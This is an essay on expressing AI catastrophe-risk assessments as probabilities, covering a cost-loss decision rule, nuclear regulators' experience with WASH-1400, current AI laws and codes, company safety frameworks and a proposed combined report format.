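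Suppose that delaying a model's release for three months would cost $50 million and would be certain to prevent a catastrophe that does $10 billion of damage. Call the cost of the precaution C, the loss L, and the probability of the catastrophe without a delay p. A delay costs C whatever happens. An immediate release costs nothing if all goes well and L if it doesn't, which is p × L on average. The delay is therefore the cheaper choice when

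p × L > C, or p > C / L

Here C / L is $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 0.5%. An official who accepts these figures should delay the release if the probability is 0.6% and allow it if the probability is 0.4%.

A policymaker might have to decide whether to delay an AI release, at a cost of $50 million, to prevent a possible $10 billion loss. A report that rates the risk "low" is no use to her if "low" covers both 0.1% and 2%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 million, so delaying would cost $40 million more on average than releasing immediately. At 2%, the expected loss is $200 million, so releasing immediately would cost $150 million more on average than delaying.

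The assessors could define "low" as below 0.5%, which would be enough for this decision. But a precaution that cost only $5 million would be worth taking at any probability above 0.05%, so the official would need a different definition of "low" to decide on it. With a probability, she could make both decisions from one report.

The probability doesn't have to be precise. If the assessors put the chance of catastrophe somewhere between 1% and 30%, the whole range is above the 0.5% threshold and the official should delay. If they put it between 0.1% and 2%, the range includes the threshold, so she would be unsure and might pay for more evidence.

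The official can use the same rule to work out how much that evidence is worth. Suppose the assessors' best estimate is 0.3%, because they see a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 2.1%. Without more evidence, she should allow the release, at an expected cost of $30 million. If a perfect test could tell her which figure is right, she would delay only if the risk were 2.1%. Her expected cost would fall to $14 million (0.1 × $50 million + 0.9 × $10 million), so the test is worth up to $16 million. If the assessors were sure of the 0.3%, the test would be worth nothing. An official therefore needs to know the assessors' analytic confidence as well as the probability.

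The assessors' 15% in the invented example can't be used as p, because it is the probability of a test score, not of a catastrophe. Suppose a model below the threshold adds no risk. If a model above it had a 2% chance of leading to the $10 billion loss, the overall probability would be 0.3%, and the official should allow the release. If that chance were 5%, the overall probability would be 0.75%, and she should delay. Her decision depends on whether the chance that a model above the threshold leads to the loss is more or less than about one in thirty, and nobody has given her an estimate of it.

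### What the rule leaves out

Few precautions work perfectly. If a delay prevented the catastrophe 40% of the time, it would be worth $50 million only when the probability was above 1.25% (0.5% / 0.4). A delay may prevent nothing unless the developer uses the three months to improve its safeguards.

The rule also treats a certain loss of $100 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. Many people would reasonably pay more to avoid the second, especially if the damage were permanent. Delaying a model to prevent an epidemic is such a case, because the developer can still release the model later but nobody can undo an epidemic. An official who takes this into account should act at a lower probability than C / L.

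For the largest catastrophes, the rule requires more precision than any forecaster has. If the loss were $10 trillion, a $50 million delay would be justified at any probability above one in 200,000. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to numeric estimates is strongest here, because a small change in a guess would reverse the decision.

The decision also depends on who bears the loss. The developer pays for the delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If bankruptcy limited the developer's own loss to $1 billion, delaying would save it money on average only when the probability of catastrophe was above 5%. Between 0.5% and 5%, releasing immediately would benefit the developer but leave society as a whole worse off on average, even if the developer had estimated the probability honestly.

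A delay can also harm outsiders, such as patients waiting for a drug the model would help discover. If these harms brought the total cost of delay to $200 million, the official should delay only if the probability is above 2%.

### Who decides what is acceptable

An assessor who calls a risk "acceptable" combines a factual estimate with a value judgement. Two people can agree that the chance of a catastrophe is 1% but disagree about whether that is acceptable, perhaps because one of them has a financial interest in the company developing the AI.

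Standard risk management separates risk analysis from risk evaluation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes analysis as determining how likely and how severe a harm is, and evaluation as comparing the result with criteria that the organisation has already set. Assessors are best placed to do the analysis because they know the evidence, but their expertise doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should face. People who answer to the public, such as legislators or a regulator, should set the limit on acceptable risk for a public catastrophe.

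Assessing a risk can't be completely separated from deciding what to do about it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should want stronger evidence that a drug isn't poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, and can instead report probabilities and let others decide.

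Jeffrey's reply is a reason to give numbers rather than verdicts. To write that a crossing is "ruled out", an assessor must decide how small a chance is small enough, a decision she can leave to the reader by writing "3%" instead. To reach that number, she still has to make some choices of the kind Rudner described, such as when to stop testing.

AI companies mostly set their own limits. Under the EU's code, developers choose the level of risk they will accept, but CSET explains that they must do so in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the limit for a finished product. They can still choose a lenient limit at the start, and the example of the 5% line shows why a company might.

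### How nuclear regulators came to use numbers

American nuclear regulators once avoided probabilities too. They argued that a reactor's physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, so the danger to the public was effectively zero. In 1966, experts recognised that a melted core could breach the barriers of a large reactor. The regulators then needed a probability to argue that a disaster was possible but sufficiently unlikely. An AI developer faces a similar change when its model crosses a capability threshold, because the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability to do harm.

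In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. His team traced the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump, and multiplied the probabilities of the steps in each chain. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

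Critics attacked the study at once. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group couldn't say whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with minor faults, including a valve that stuck open, and operators made it worse. Rasmussen's team had found that small failures like these contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. So the study had correctly identified the more dangerous kind of failure, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

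The NRC set numeric goals later. In 1986 it decided that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. It then adopted a benchmark for core damage of less than once in 10,000 years of operation per reactor. Across the roughly 94 reactors in the United States, that would allow about one such accident a century. The benchmark isn't a legal limit by itself, and reactors still need physical protections such as backup cooling, however small the calculated risk.

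These numbers made the industry's claims easier to check, because operators had to write down assumptions they had never stated. A reviewer could then dispute the failure rate of a particular pump. Murray and colleagues hope for the same benefit from their AI risk models.

The case for copying the core-damage benchmark is weaker. Nuclear engineers had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and a reactor's design changes little over decades. AI risk models depend mostly on expert judgement, developers replace their AI models every few months, and attackers adapt to defences. An expert who knows an AI model well might do better by estimating the yearly damage directly than by estimating twenty factors and multiplying them. The NRC also took eleven years to go from its first overall estimate to its first numeric goals. A government that set a legal limit for AI now would be enforcing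 it with estimates much less reliable than the ones the NRC stopped endorsing in 1979.

### What current rules require

None of the main rules for AI developers requires a numeric probability of catastrophe.

| Rule | Status | Is there a number for the harm? | Is there a number for its likelihood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Developers may give one | Developers may give one |
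| California's SB 53 | Law | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No |

The EU's code comes closest. It requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of risks, but lets them do so in words, such as "moderate". They must also describe and justify their criteria for accepting a risk, including tiers based on measurable capabilities.

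The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. They may also draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Anyone with access to these estimates could score them within a year or two and so build up a track record, which estimates of catastrophe can't provide.

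California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The definition doesn't specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. Large developers have to publish their thresholds and summaries of their risk assessments, and a summary that called the risk "low" without giving a probability could comply.

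The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove that "low" was false, but the case would be much easier if a company published 0.5% after estimating 5% in its internal documents. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to avoid numbers. However, the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith, so such an estimate shouldn't lead to a penalty just because a disaster follows.

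SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. Investigators could then compare a published verdict of "low" risk with what the company had written privately.

New York's RAISE Act also covers only large developers of frontier models, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. It gave no probability at which a risk becomes unreasonable, a gap it shared with California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's disclosure rules but didn't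 add a numeric probability.

The White House accord of September 2026 is even less specific. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, to have outsiders evaluate the models, and to have an independent board committee review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it.

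On December 3, the six companies accepted deadlines. Each should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

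An auditor could therefore start work a month before the company has any standards to audit. The published milestones let each company decide how to word its standards, and what the auditor can establish will depend on that wording. If a standard requires risk to be "low", an auditor can confirm little more than that someone at the company judged it to be low, but if it requires the chance of a specified harm to be below 0.5%, the auditor can examine the calculation.

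### The missing half of companies' risk limits

Companies could adopt numeric limits without waiting for a law, but by December 2025 none had done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, including all six that later signed the accord, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

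No company had expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, though several had specified the severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defined it as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company specified what probability of such harm it would accept, and the two state laws don't specify one either.

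This omission can change the decision. If severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, means a $200 billion loss, then under the cost-loss rule a delay costing $50 million is worthwhile at any probability above one in 4,000. A company could sincerely call a risk of one in 500 "low" and release a model even though the delay would be worthwhile.

Google DeepMind was vaguer, describing its thresholds as points of "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase. It also declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying its thresholds for that risk were still exploratory. This explanation was at least candid, and a limit based on an untrusted threshold would be arbitrary.

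Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had committed to a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. This seems a more serious failing than the lack of a probability of catastrophe, because a company can measure how often jailbreaks succeed in its own tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI also let themselves judge their own risk relative to their competitors'. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little extra risk. Each company could reason this way while the total risk kept rising. A fixed acceptance limit would prevent this, but it would sometimes hold back a careful company when its absence from the market makes nobody safer.

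These scores favour numbers, because the reviewers worked at SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models and helped to write the framework from which they took their criteria. The reviewers read only the policies, and companies may do more in private than they promise in public. They also assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced. But readers can check whether a policy contains a probability, and Anthropic still rated its risks in words in its 2026 risk reports.

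### A combined report

An assessor doesn't have to choose between a verdict and a probability. For the invented example, a combined report could fit on half a page:

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Moved but not tripped. |
| Score | 45, against a threshold of 60. The previous model scored 20 under the same conditions. |
| Probability | About 15%, and plausibly 5–30%, that better tools or more attempts would bring this model to 60. About 40%, and plausibly 20–60%, that its successor will reach 60 within six months. |
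| Analytic confidence | Moderate. The team had three weeks with the model but could not examine its internals. |
| What would change the estimate | An outside laboratory will repeat the test with better tools by 1 March. A score of 60 or more would show that the model is over the threshold. A score below 50 would lower the 15% to about 3%. |
| Action | Before testing began, the board decided to add safeguards unless the chance of a crossing was below 5%. The developer will add them before release. |

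The verdict alone suggests that the developer can carry on as normal, but the probability triggers the safeguards. The whole range is at or above the board's limit, so nobody needs to argue about whether the best estimate should be 10% or 15%.

A verdict such as "not tripped" takes little effort to write, but journalists may quote it and leave out the rest. Writers can reduce this risk by putting the probability in the same sentence as the verdict. Readers in the experiments also understood numbers best when they were placed this way.

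A published score gives competitors information about the model, and an attacker may use it to choose which model to misuse. Readers may also compare the score with another company's score on a different test. The details could go only to regulators, but then outsiders couldn't check the verdict.

Estimating the probability takes experts' time. When Murray and colleagues asked human experts about one ransomware scenario for their cyber risk models, the work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Nine such scenarios would cost about $90,000, which is tiny compared with a $50 million delay. The eight weeks are a bigger problem for a company that releases a new model every few months. Surveying the assessment team would be quicker but would produce a less reliable number, and the report should state how the team arrived at it.

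An author who wrote "low confidence" can use that rating to excuse almost any error. Stating what access the team had takes one more sentence and gives the reader a checkable fact.

Assessors are uncomfortable saying in advance what would change their estimate, because they may later have to admit that they were wrong. A developer can also learn from such a statement which test to avoid. Naming the laboratory and date for the test makes it harder to avoid, but the developer then has to pay for a second test and risk an unwelcome result shortly after release.

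The attached action reduces the developer's flexibility. The safeguards may block legitimate researchers from using a model that turns out to be harmless, and a fixed limit of 5% gives everyone who wants an early release a reason to argue that the probability is 4%. Someone with authority also has to choose the limit and defend it. Companies have so far avoided doing this, and none of the four sets of rules requires it.

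An official with time for only one sentence could get most of what she needs from this one: "The risk indicator has moved but has not crossed its threshold, and there is about a 15% chance (range 5–30%) that better tests would show a crossing, so the developer will add safeguards before release."
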